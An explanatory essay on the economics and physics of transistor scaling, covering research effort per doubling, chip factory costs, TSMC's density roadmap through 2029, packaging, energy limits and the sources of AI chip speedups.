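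From Prescott in 2004 to Nvidia's Rubin in 2026, transistor counts doubled every 1.9 years, slightly faster than the two-year doubling Moore forecast in 1975, although Rubin is an AI chip made of several pieces of silicon. Intel's processors, however, had only about a fifteenth as many transistors by 2018 as Moore's forecast predicted.

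## What each doubling costs in research and factories

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years into the 2010s, even after voltages stopped falling. Chipmakers kept up that pace by putting more research into each doubling. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

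### Counting researchers from spending

To get the 18-fold figure, the four economists added up the research and development (R&D) spending of the main companies behind Moore's law, including Intel, and divided it by the average wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the companies could have hired with the money, not the number they employed. The wage data put the average pay of men with a four-year degree at $20,516 in 1976, according to *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the economists' paper. At that wage, $100 million of R&D counts as about 4,900 researchers. Dividing by wages removes the effect of inflation. It should also allow for differences in talent, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

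Bloom and his co-authors measured the output of this research by the percentage growth in transistors per chip, which they treated as a stable 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. This is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of about 42% a year, or a doubling every two years. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Because the number of researchers rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level.

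Over 43 years, research effort grew by an average of 7.0% a year, doubling every 10.3 years. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.5% a year, halving every 10.3 years.

### How growing effort produced constant growth

A simple formula connects the two trends. Let A be the number of transistors on a chip and S the research effort:

growth rate of A = c × S / A^β

Here c is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. If β is zero, the growth rate is proportional to effort, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth. An 18-fold rise in effort would then have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, pointed out in the 1990s that the American economy did not behave this way either. Romer said in a 2018 interview that Jones was right to include some form of diminishing returns.

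For the growth rate to stay constant, research effort (S) must rise in proportion to A^β, where A is the number of transistors per chip. Guzey and colleagues use a 1.16-million-fold increase in transistors per chip from 1971 to 2014, which is 20.1 doublings. Effort rose 18-fold over those years, so β = ln 18 / ln 1,160,000, or about 0.21. Each doubling therefore took about 15% more researchers than the one before.

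That 15% compounds. Under the formula, if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, a chip in 2014 would have had about 700 times as many transistors as one in 1971, instead of 1.16 million times as many. The doubling time would have lengthened from 2.1 years to 8.3.

If effort grows at a constant percentage rate, so does density, and density's logarithmic growth rate equals that of effort divided by β. Density's growth rate can keep rising only if effort's growth rate keeps rising too.

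### Does the 18-fold figure hold up?

Guzey and his co-authors object to how the economists define research output. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, researchers became about 64,000 times *more* productive between 1971 and 2014. Both definitions fit the same curve. The choice matters for the question in the paper's title, but accelerating growth means a rising percentage rate, so the percentage definition is the relevant one here. The economists replied in 2021 that ideas have no natural unit and that their paper was about exponential growth.

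A second objection concerns which spending to count. Only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors, so much of its R&D probably went elsewhere. The economists' own adjustment for this lowers the increase in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. The critics then halve that figure, assuming that semiconductor research had spread to other products, such as solar cells and sensors. The table shows what each figure implies.

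| Rise in effort, 1971 to 2014 | Growth in effort per year | Extra researchers for each doubling | Doubling time in 2014 if effort had stayed flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-fold | 7.0% | 15% | 8.3 years |
| 8-fold | 5.0% | 11% | 6.6 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3% | 7% | 5.1 years |

Even the lowest of these figures implies that growth with flat effort would have slowed to less than half its original rate.

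To remove the remaining fourfold increase, the critics must also assume that the best engineers left for software and that the typical chip researcher slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, which they estimate would cut ideas per person by a factor of four. Wages may not capture such a decline, because pay often does not follow ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average graduate. If ageing, bureaucratic companies also made researchers half as effective, as the critics also suppose, ideas would have become easier to find.

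They call this exercise hypothetical and consider it implausible that the effort needed for a doubling stayed constant. The assumptions about talent and bureaucracy matter less for the question of acceleration, because the industry had to pay for more research to get each doubling whether the physics became harder, the researchers became less able or their employers became slower.

Transistor density may also be too narrow a measure of what the research achieved. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an OECD essay, Kressel pointed to improvements that density misses, such as placing memory closer to logic and shortening the delays between chips. Counting these would make the fall in research productivity smaller. But doublings of density after 2004 brought smaller gains in speed and energy efficiency than earlier ones. A measure based on the speed of single processors would therefore show a steeper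 fall, although counting the work of all a chip's cores would make that fall smaller.

Data from after 2014 are unlikely to reverse the result. EEJournal's *Re-interpreting Moore's Law* reports that Intel lengthened its planned interval between nodes from two years to three. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to increase chip density by only about 20% over its current N2 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Unless research effort has also fallen, research productivity has dropped further.

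### Rock's law and the price of a factory

Research is only part of the cost of a doubling, because each new process also needs equipment and often a new factory. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In 1997, Bell and Gray estimated that it doubled every three.

Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. Suppose factory costs double every four years, density doubles every two, and each factory processes the same area of silicon. A factory built four years later would cost twice as much but make four times as many transistors, so the factory cost per transistor would halve. If density took longer than four years to double, the factory cost per transistor would rise.

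Recent factory costs have grown more slowly than Rock's law predicts. In 2015 Samsung planned a plant costing about $14 billion. If costs had doubled every four years, as the law predicts, a plant would cost $94 billion by 2026. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the new money would probably build four or more plants, including some for packaging chips. They would cost at most $25 billion each on average, which would mean a doubling time of at least 13 years since 2015. The comparison is rough, because the plants differ in size and location and a packaging plant usually costs less than a chip factory.

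Total investment has risen faster than the price of a single factory. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from between $52 billion and $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and planned to spend 70% to 80% of it on advanced processes. In the second quarter it invested $15.7 billion, or 39% of its revenue. Much of this spending adds capacity to meet demand for AI chips, so the budget has risen faster than the cost of moving to a finer process. In Taiwan alone, TSMC is building or planning 13 advanced factories and packaging plants.

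Lithography machines are among the most expensive equipment in these factories. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation. A standard EUV machine costs roughly $200 million, and the newest type, which can print finer lines, costs nearly $400 million. The cost of printing has risen less than the price of the machines, because one EUV exposure can replace several exposures with the older light.

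High fixed costs have driven most companies out of leading-edge chipmaking. More than twenty had leading-edge factories in the early 2000s. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make advanced processors on a large scale, while a few others, such as Micron and SK Hynix, make advanced memory. Each departure left the remaining companies with more customers to share the cost of the next process. This helped the industry afford rising costs, but with only three large processor makers left, further departures can help little more.

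### Five to seven years from development to volume

Wei said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. On another earnings call, reported by the trade site SemiWiki, he said a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. He had a commercial reason to emphasise these lead times, since analysts were asking about competitors, including Elon Musk's planned Terafab. But they also limit TSMC, which said it could not meet demand.

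Growth can be steady despite a long lead time, because a company can work on several processes at once. But the lead time does slow the feedback loop. A process that engineers began developing in 2026 using the latest computers would reach high-volume production between 2031 and 2033. Designers can produce improved chips sooner on an existing process, but gains that depend on a new process can't arrive until the factory is ready.

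### Did transistors stop getting cheaper after 28 nanometres?

Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell 20% to 30% a year on average for most of the history of integrated circuits. Prices in Kressel's essay suggest a similar rate. A single transistor sold for $1 in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them cost under $3 around 2021, so the price per transistor halved about every two years on average. These two prices don't show whether the decline had slowed or stopped by the end of that period.

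The dispute begins with the 28-nanometre node, which entered production in 2011. At finer nodes, manufacturers had to print some layers in several exposures and build transistors with a raised, three-dimensional channel. Both changes added steps and raised the cost of each wafer. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that the cost of a logic gate stopped falling at 28 nanometres and rose slightly at the next node. Kressel also wrote that production costs per transistor were starting to rise, so the finest processes were worth using only for products that needed the highest performance. EEJournal reported that many products were staying on older nodes, partly because they were cheaper.

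Intel, by contrast, presented figures showing that its cost per transistor was still falling at 14 nanometres. Its cost per square millimetre was rising faster than before, but the number of transistors it fitted into that area was growing fast enough to outweigh the increase.

Both sides could be right about different manufacturers. TSMC's 16-nanometre process kept much of the wiring of its 20-nanometre process, so density rose little while the new transistors added cost. Intel shrank both the wiring and the transistors at 14 nanometres.

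Intel was also describing its own cost of making a transistor, while customers of a contract manufacturer such as TSMC pay a price that includes the manufacturer's profit. At a gross margin of 50%, a wafer that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000. At TSMC's margin of 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the same wafer would sell for about $15,500. A customer could therefore pay more per transistor even if the manufacturer's cost had fallen.

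A new process is expensive until yields and output rise, so an estimate from a node's first year can show a cost increase that later disappears. TSMC, for example, expected the rapid expansion of its N2 process to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026.

Evidence from product prices is mixed. Flamm's quality-adjusted index for Intel desktop processors shows that price declines slowed markedly during the 2010s. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel reached the opposite conclusion about Intel's chips, in part because they thought Intel's list prices had become a poor guide to quality-adjusted prices.

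The evidence suggests that the cost per transistor kept falling after 28 nanometres, at least at some companies, but more slowly. Smaller density gains leave less room for savings. When density doubled, the cost per transistor fell as long as the cost of processing a wafer less than doubled. With A14's density gain of about 20%, each transistor would become more expensive if the wafer cost rose by more than that.

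### How much better computers helped

Engineers used increasingly powerful computers to design chips throughout this period. According to EEJournal, design-automation software, which turns a high-level description of a circuit into a detailed layout, made designers more productive than they would have imagined a few years earlier. Kurzweil was right about this feedback loop, because no one could place billions of transistors by hand.

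The estimate of 15% more researchers per doubling already includes the help from faster computers. Bloom and colleagues counted what companies spent on research, so any gain from faster computers beyond what those computers cost appears as higher research productivity. Productivity still fell, so the difficulty of the work grew faster than the tools improved.

With constant research effort, their estimates give dA/dt = k·A^(1−0.21). Hyperbolic growth follows the same kind of equation, dA/dt = k·A^(1+e), but with e above zero instead of at −0.21. For e to be positive, better computers would have had to raise research productivity faster than rising difficulty lowered it. In Kurzweil's equations the growth rate rises with spending, but under Moore's law it stayed about the same while research effort rose at least several-fold.

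Compound growth in transistors therefore depended on compound growth in research. Research cannot grow faster than the whole economy forever unless machines, such as AI systems, take over more of the work. If research effort grew only 3% a year, close to the usual growth rate of the world economy, then by the same formula transistor density would eventually double about every five years.

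## Transistor scaling from 2016 to the 2029 roadmap, and the physical limits

Growing research budgets kept transistor density doubling about every two years until around 2018. The gains have since become much smaller. On TSMC's published plans, the density of logic circuits, the part of a chip that calculates, will soon take about a decade to double. Transistor counts per product are still rising quickly, mainly because manufacturers put more silicon into each one.

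### What a node name measures

Names such as N2, for a "2-nanometre" process, date from a time when the number was tied to a length. According to the physicist Richard Jones's Soft Machines essay *Moore's Law, past and future*, the name had a stable relationship with the length of a transistor's gate from 1982 to 2002. That relationship broke down after 2012, when manufacturers switched to transistors with raised channels, and Jones now considers the names a marketing device.

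The 2021 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, expected a 2-nanometre process to place gates 45 nanometres apart and wires 20 nanometres apart, so the process's name does not match any important dimension of the chip. Multiplying the two distances gives 900 square nanometres, the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Richard Jones plotted this area for processes since 1994 and found that it halved every 2.2 years until 2002, then shrank slightly more slowly until 2009. Raised channels prolonged the trend for about another decade, but the curve flattens at the 2-nanometre node.

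Outsiders now find it harder to check such figures. Scotten Jones (2025), an analyst at TechInsights, complained in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's technical paper on N2 left out the spacing of gates and wires. For the newest processes, the public record therefore consists mostly of TSMC's claims about how each one compares with the last.

### TSMC's density gains from N7 to A12

The table combines figures from TSMC's technology pages, its *Logic* and the roadmap TSMC (2026) announced in April. The N3 and N3E gains come from AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility*. "Chip" density is TSMC's estimate for a whole chip, which also contains memory and analog circuits.

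| Node | Volume production | Density gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | 3× logic | N16 |
| N5 | 2020 | 1.84× logic | N7 |
| N3 | late 2022 | 1.7× logic | N5 |
| N3E | 2023 | 1.6× logic, 1.3× chip | N5 |
| N2 | late 2025 | 1.2× logic, 1.15× chip | N3E |
| A16 | 2026 or 2027 | 1.07 to 1.10× chip | N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | 1.02 to 1.03× logic | N2P |
| A14 | 2028 | 1.20 to 1.25× logic | N2 |
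| A13 | 2029 | 1.06× | A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | no figure announced | A14 |

N2P is a faster version of N2 with the same design rules, so either can serve as the baseline for density. TSMC (2025) promised that A14 would be "more than 20%" denser, and later estimates are 23% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, 2026) and 25% (Schilling, *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, 2026).

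These gains imply that the doubling time for logic density was slightly under two years from N16, which entered volume production in 2015, to N7. It was 2.3 years from N7 to N5 and about six years over the two steps from N5 to N2. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, and TSMC plans to mass-produce A14 in the second half of 2028. A gain of 20% to 25% over that interval would mean a doubling time of 8 to 11 years.

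If density doubled every two years, it would rise 2.6-fold between N2 and A14. From N7 in 2018 to A13 in 2029, TSMC's claimed gains in logic density multiply to about 4.6-fold, whereas doubling every two years would give nearly 50-fold. Density is still rising, but its yearly percentage growth has fallen sharply.

Whole chips have gained even less density than logic alone. TSMC calculates chip density as a weighted average of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, according to WikiChip Fuse's *N3E Replaces N3; Comes In Many Flavors*. For N3E, a 1.6-fold gain in logic density alone would give 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. This matches TSMC's published figure, so memory and analog circuits evidently contributed almost nothing to the gain.

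An average of this kind also overstates the density gain. If the weights are shares of the old chip's area, the new chip needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.81 of that area, which is a density gain of 1.23. Even if logic shrank to nothing, the chip would still need half its old area, a limit of the same kind as Amdahl's law.

### Why on-chip memory almost stopped shrinking

Processor caches are made of SRAM, memory that stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. SRAM was still shrinking quickly in 2018, when N7's cell had 0.37 times the area of its 16-nanometre predecessor, according to Cadence, which makes chip-design software. N5's cell, at 0.021 square micrometres, was about a quarter smaller than N7's. But WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* reported that the original N3 process made the cell only 5% smaller than N5's, and that N3E's cell was the same size as N5's.

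TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* explains why logic kept shrinking. A transistor with raised channels, called fins, usually has several side by side. As engineers made each fin carry more current, they could use fewer fins, which made the logic cell shorter. They couldn't do the same with the densest SRAM cells, which had no spare fins to remove.

Reported SRAM density still rose, by 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2, and Schilling gives 28% for the next step to A14. These figures are for whole memory arrays, which include both the cells and the circuits that select and read them. Scotten Jones pointed out that the overhead from these circuits varies between nodes. The last column below multiplies cell size by array density to give the share of each array occupied by cells.

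| Node | Cell, square micrometres | Array, million bits per square millimetre | Share of area in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.027 | 25 | 68% |
| N5 | 0.021 | 32 | 67% |
| N3E | 0.021 | 34 | 71% |
| N2 | 0.021 (disputed) | 38 | 80% |
| A14 | just under 0.017 | 48 | about 82% |

Sources disagree about the size of N2's SRAM cell. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives about 0.0175 square micrometres, while Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14 : le retour de la miniaturisation de la SRAM* (2026), citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, gives 0.021. The larger figure fits the other data better, because if N2's cell were already 0.0175, A14's would be only about 3% smaller, which could hardly produce a 28% gain in array density. Most of the improvement from N5 to N2 therefore probably came from trimming the circuits around the cells.

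From N5 in 2020 to N2 in 2025, SRAM density grew so slowly that doubling at that rate would take more than 20 years. Including the planned A14 gain shortens the doubling time to about 14 years.

### Gates on every side, and power from behind

TSMC switched from fin-shaped transistors, or finFETs, to gate-all-around transistors at N2. In a finFET, the gate wraps around three sides of an upright channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. This allows the gate to limit leakage current in a shorter channel. Lapedus notes in *Intel, TSMC To Describe Next-Gen Transistors at IEDM* that designers also gain flexibility because they can choose the width of a sheet, whereas a finFET can be widened only by adding whole fins.

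The change improved power use more than density. For N2, TSMC claims 30% less power than its 3-nanometre process at the same speed, but only about 15% higher chip density.

A second change is in the wiring. Chips have traditionally carried both signals and power in metal layers above the transistors, where thick power lines compete with signal wires for space. TSMC's A16 process moves the power lines to the back of the chip, beneath the transistors. This shortens the current's path, so less voltage is lost, and it frees space on the front. Neither gain requires smaller transistors. Ohara (2026), in the Japanese article *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明!*, reports 7% to 10% higher density, and either 8% to 10% more speed at the same power or 15% to 20% less power at the same speed.

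Moving the power lines to the back of the chip can free that space only once. It also raises manufacturing costs, and Scotten Jones heard that designers of large data-centre chips wanted it while phone-chip designers did not. TSMC therefore plans A14 without backside power and A12 with it. A13 is a shrink of A14 with every length 3% shorter, so the same circuit needs 6% less area (0.97² ≈ 0.94).

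### Intel, Samsung and imec

Intel plans larger density increases, starting from a lower density. It introduced gate-all-around transistors and backside power together in its 18A process, which entered production in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* lists 18A at 1.3 times the density of the previous process, Intel 3, and the next process, 14A, at 1.3 times the density of 18A. If 14A arrives in 2028, a date Tom's Hardware marks as uncertain, Intel's density is on pace to double every six to eight years. Scotten Jones estimated that TSMC's N2 has the densest logic, followed by 18A and then Samsung's equivalent process, but he expected 18A to be the fastest.

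Samsung was the first to adopt gate-all-around transistors, at its 3-nanometre node, and now focuses on raising the share of chips that work. Its roadmap consists mostly of small revisions.

The larger changes come after 2029. Logic gates use pairs of transistors, one conducting with electrons and the other with the gaps electrons leave behind. Today these sit side by side, but manufacturers hope to stack them in a design called a complementary FET, or CFET. An intermediate design, the forksheet, would move the two closer together, with an insulating wall between them. The Belgian research centre imec has dropped the forksheet from its roadmap, and Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露!*, thinks TSMC is also leaning towards skipping it, though the company has not said so outright. TSMC has built a working CFET memory cell.

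The 2023 industry roadmap that Richard Jones cites schedules stacked transistors for 2031 and projects that they will roughly double density. If they arrive on time and double the density of A13, logic density will have risen about 2.6-fold since N2, a doubling every four years. So even the most important planned change would not restore the two-year pace. After stacked transistors arrive, the roadmap includes more layers of circuits but no further shrinking.

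### More silicon in every package

A lithography machine can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once, an area engineers call a reticle. A larger processor therefore needs several pieces of silicon, or dies. TSMC mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring, together with stacks of memory chips. Nvidia's Rubin has two large compute dies and eight memory stacks. Techzine's *TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC wants to fit ten dies and twenty stacks into one package by 2028.

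That means five times as many compute dies in two years. Ten dies like Rubin's would hold about 1.7 trillion transistors without any improvement in density. The base is due to grow from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 14 in 2028, doubling about every 18 months.

The extra transistors need almost proportionally more silicon and power. If a package grows from two dies to ten and moves from N3E to N2P, each die can hold 1.2 times as much logic, so the package has six times as many logic transistors. N2P uses 36% less power at the same speed, so the package needs 3.8 times as much power (6 × 0.64) and does only 1.6 times as much work per joule.

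A package with many dies also uses a large part of a silicon wafer. Ohara calculates that a wafer holds 93 dies of 20 by 30 millimetres, of which 53 work if there is one defect per ten square centimetres. A ten-die package would use nearly a fifth of the working dies, compared with less than 4% for a two-die package. Heat is another difficulty, because the materials in a package expand by different amounts as it warms up.

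Splitting a processor into several dies can save money. A defect ruins one small die instead of a whole large chip, and designers can choose a different process for each part. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of putting logic on N3E, memory on the cheaper N5 and input/output circuits on N7, since memory and input/output circuits gain little from finer lines.

TSMC also plans a wafer-sized system of 40 reticles for 2029. A year before making this plan, it had scheduled this type of product for 2027. A standard wafer has the area of about 82 reticles, so package size could double only once more before reaching that limit. Stacking dies vertically avoids the limit, and TSMC expects to offer one A14 die on top of another in 2029, but two active layers produce twice the heat under the same surface.

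### Is Moore's law dead?

People who disagree about this often accept the same figures and mean different things by the law.

| Holder | What has to continue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Jones | steady exponential growth in transistor density | over |
| Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad, semiconductor analysts | falling cost per transistor | dead |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | twice the performance at the same price every 18 months | dead |
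| Pat Gelsinger, head of Intel until 2024 | growth in transistors per package | alive |

The recent density figures support Richard Jones, whose definition requires a stable doubling time. The doubling time for TSMC's transistor density has risen from about two years to around ten. Jones considers the looser claim, that computing power keeps increasing, more arguable, because specialised designs, better software and packaging still deliver gains.

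Patel and Ahmad (2022) based their verdict on the cost of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, but it may also apply to N2. Scotten Jones discussed reports that TSMC would charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer, compared with less than $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. Since N2 chips are only about 15% denser, each transistor would cost at least 30% more at that price. Jones expected the real price to be lower, but transistors would get cheaper only if it were below about $23,000.

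Gelsinger said Moore's law was "alive and well" in 2022, when Intel's largest packages had about 100 billion transistors and the company aimed for a trillion by 2030, which would require a doubling every 2.4 years. Rubin, with 336 billion in 2026, is very close to that pace. But counting transistors per package includes growth in silicon area, so his definition of the law is the easiest to satisfy. In 2023, Gelsinger said the pace had slowed to a doubling about every three years.

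Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, offered a compromise in which growth continues but each doubling takes longer. He replaced the straight line on a logarithmic chart with

log(density) = a·x / ln(x) + b

where x is the number of years since 1943, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The growth rate falls slowly and never reaches zero. Zhang put the current doubling time at more than three years and cautiously bet that his formula would hold for another twenty.

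The formula correctly predicts a slowdown, but one that is far too small. Its growth rate is proportional to 1/ln(x) − 1/ln(x)², whatever the value of a. If the doubling time was two years in 1975, the formula gives only 2.3 years for 2022 and about 2.4 for 2028. TSMC's plans imply a doubling time four times as long. A curve fitted to decades of data smooths over the break around 2020, much as a single straight line hid the slowdown in energy efficiency after 2000.

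### How small a transistor can get

The size of atoms limits how small transistors can get, but today's circuits are still far from that limit in total area. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres. An SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometres has six transistors, so each takes up an average of 3,500 square nanometres, equal to a square about 59 nanometres, or 110 repeats, on a side.

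Some parts are much closer to the limit. The sheets in a gate-all-around transistor are only about ten crystal repeats thick. If the gate is shorter than roughly five nanometres, electrons can tunnel through the barrier beneath it, so the transistor never fully switches off. Neighbouring transistors also need room for insulation and electrical contacts, so each takes up much more space than its channel.

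*Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, used such limits to forecast the performance of graphics processors, the type of chip most AI systems run on. They fitted a model to 1,948 processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the progress. After adding limits on miniaturisation, they predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That is about 1.5 to 15 times the speed of Nvidia's H100 of 2022, which reaches about 67 trillion. The forecast assumes no major change in technology. AI chips can also gain speed by using shorter numbers, and a package with more dies could exceed the predicted maximum by using more silicon.

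### The least energy an operation can use

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT·ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the output does not reveal which of the three it received.

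The supercomputer El Capitan uses about 16 trillionths of a joule per operation, nearly six billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the waste, because one operation on 64-bit numbers erases thousands of bits.

Conventional chips can't reach Landauer's minimum, partly because thermal noise causes errors. If 100 billion transistors each switch a billion times a second, and the designer tolerates one such error a year, the chance of an error per switch must be below 1 in 3 × 10²⁷. That chance is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy used per switch, so E must be at least 63 kT, about 90 times Landauer's minimum.

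A micrometre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads, and charging it to 0.7 volts takes 10⁻¹⁶ joules from the supply, some 34,000 times the minimum. Smaller transistors reduce this energy only if they shorten the wires or allow a lower voltage.

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient CMOS processors could become in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the standard way of building logic from paired transistors. By adding up the energy used by switching, wires and leakage, they reached a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. An operation at that limit would still use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

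A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. Reaching it would take about 20 years at the rate Koomey and Naffziger reported for the period after 2000, one doubling every 2.6 years. Improvements in manufacturing alone would take longer. Scotten Jones found that the power savings TSMC announced from its 28-nanometre process to N2 together amount to less than a ninefold gain in efficiency. That is one doubling every 4.4 years at best over those 14 years, close to the four years expected when voltage stays fixed.

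Zhang calculated that computers would reach Landauer's limit around 2050 if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. But since 2000 it had been doubling only about every 2.6 years. At that rate, the 32 doublings that would have taken 50 years take 83, which moves the date to the 2080s. By Ho and his co-authors' estimate, conventional chips would stop improving long before then.

### What new devices would have to achieve

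Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in principle use less energy. In reversible logic, every gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. This takes extra gates and memory, and the machine must run calculations backwards to clear intermediate results without erasing them.

The circuit must also recover the energy it puts into its wires. Charging a capacitance C to voltage V all at once wastes ½CV², whatever the resistance R. Raising the voltage slowly over a time t reduces the loss to about (RC/t)·CV². With t at 200 times RC, the loss is 1% of the usual amount, but the circuit runs perhaps 50 to 100 times slower, so doing the same work per second requires proportionally more circuits. Leakage also wastes more energy per step because each step takes longer. Reversible computers would therefore need very cheap circuits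 that leak very little and an efficient way to recycle the charge.

Another approach is a switch that works at a lower voltage. If a new device needed only 20 millivolts of threshold voltage for a tenfold cut in leakage, instead of 60, designers could lower all voltages to a third and cut switching energy ninefold, including the energy spent on wires. The device would also have to match today's transistors in speed, reliability and cost, with hundreds of billions of them on each chip.

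A ninefold gain is just over three doublings. For energy efficiency to keep doubling every two years from 2026 to 2050, it would have to double twelve times, or improve about 4,100-fold. If conventional chips can still improve 200-fold, new devices would have to be about 20 times more efficient than the best possible conventional chip just to keep the growth rate constant.

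## Computing per dollar in AI chips, 2006 to 2026

Nvidia's leading AI chip could carry out about 5,000 times as many operations per second in 2024 as its counterpart in 2012. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a factor of only three to smaller transistors and most of the rest to circuits built for AI and numbers with fewer bits (Dally, 2026). Most of those gains can be made only once. AI chips have also become more expensive, so computing per dollar has grown much more slowly than computing per chip.

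### Thousands of simple units

Manufacturers first designed graphics processors, or GPUs, to calculate the colours of millions of pixels. Every pixel needs the same few operations, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units, while an ordinary processor has a few fast cores. This layout also suits neural networks, whose main operation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, takes many small multiplications that don't depend on one another, so Amdahl's law does little to limit the speedup from running them in parallel.

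Ordinary processors spend nearly all their energy handling instructions. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) describes a mobile processor that uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, although adding two 16-bit numbers takes only 0.03 picojoules. GPUs avoid much of this overhead because they don't guess which way a program will branch. They still need about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its numbers, so Nvidia made each instruction do more work. The last two columns below are calculated from Dally's figures for 16-bit numbers.

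| One instruction performs | Operations | Energy for arithmetic, picojoules | Share of energy lost to overhead | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four of each | 8 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 |
| A small matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 21% | 1.1 |

Nvidia introduced the matrix instruction in 2017 and markets the circuits behind it as "tensor cores". Google's TPUs, designed specifically for AI, also have large circuits for multiplying matrices.

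Using shorter numbers also saves energy. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits in both cuts the work to a quarter. Dally's figures fit this rule: multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2. Nvidia's 2012 chips ran neural networks on 32-bit numbers. Later generations added 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and Blackwell added 4-bit formats in 2024.

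A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. To make that enough, Nvidia gives each group of 16 numbers its own scaling factor, which raises the storage needed to 4.5 bits per number. Its software also clips rare extreme numbers, so that the 16 values cover the range where most numbers lie. Dally says this clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

Memory has improved less than arithmetic. Reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 640 picojoules, more than 170 times the energy of multiplying two such numbers. AI chips therefore keep data in small memories beside the arithmetic units where possible, and manufacturers mount stacks of fast memory in the same package.

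The speed of this memory often limits how fast a chatbot can respond, because a chip must read the whole model to produce each token, a word or part of a word. If a model occupies 100 billion bytes and the chip reads 10 trillion bytes a second, one user gets at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. A chip serving many users at once can use each read to produce a token for every one of them. By Dally's figures, peak arithmetic speed rose fivefold from Nvidia's H100 to Blackwell, while memory speed rose only about threefold, from 3.4 to 10 trillion bytes a second.

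### Which gains can recur

In 2023, Dally broke down a thousandfold gain in peak speed over about ten years into its contributing factors. His 2026 lecture extended the breakdown to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years. He did not give a new figure for complex instructions in 2026, so the 13 below is 5,000 divided by the other factors.

| Source of the gain | In the 1,000-fold gain | In the 5,000-fold gain |
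|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| More work per instruction | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Finer transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
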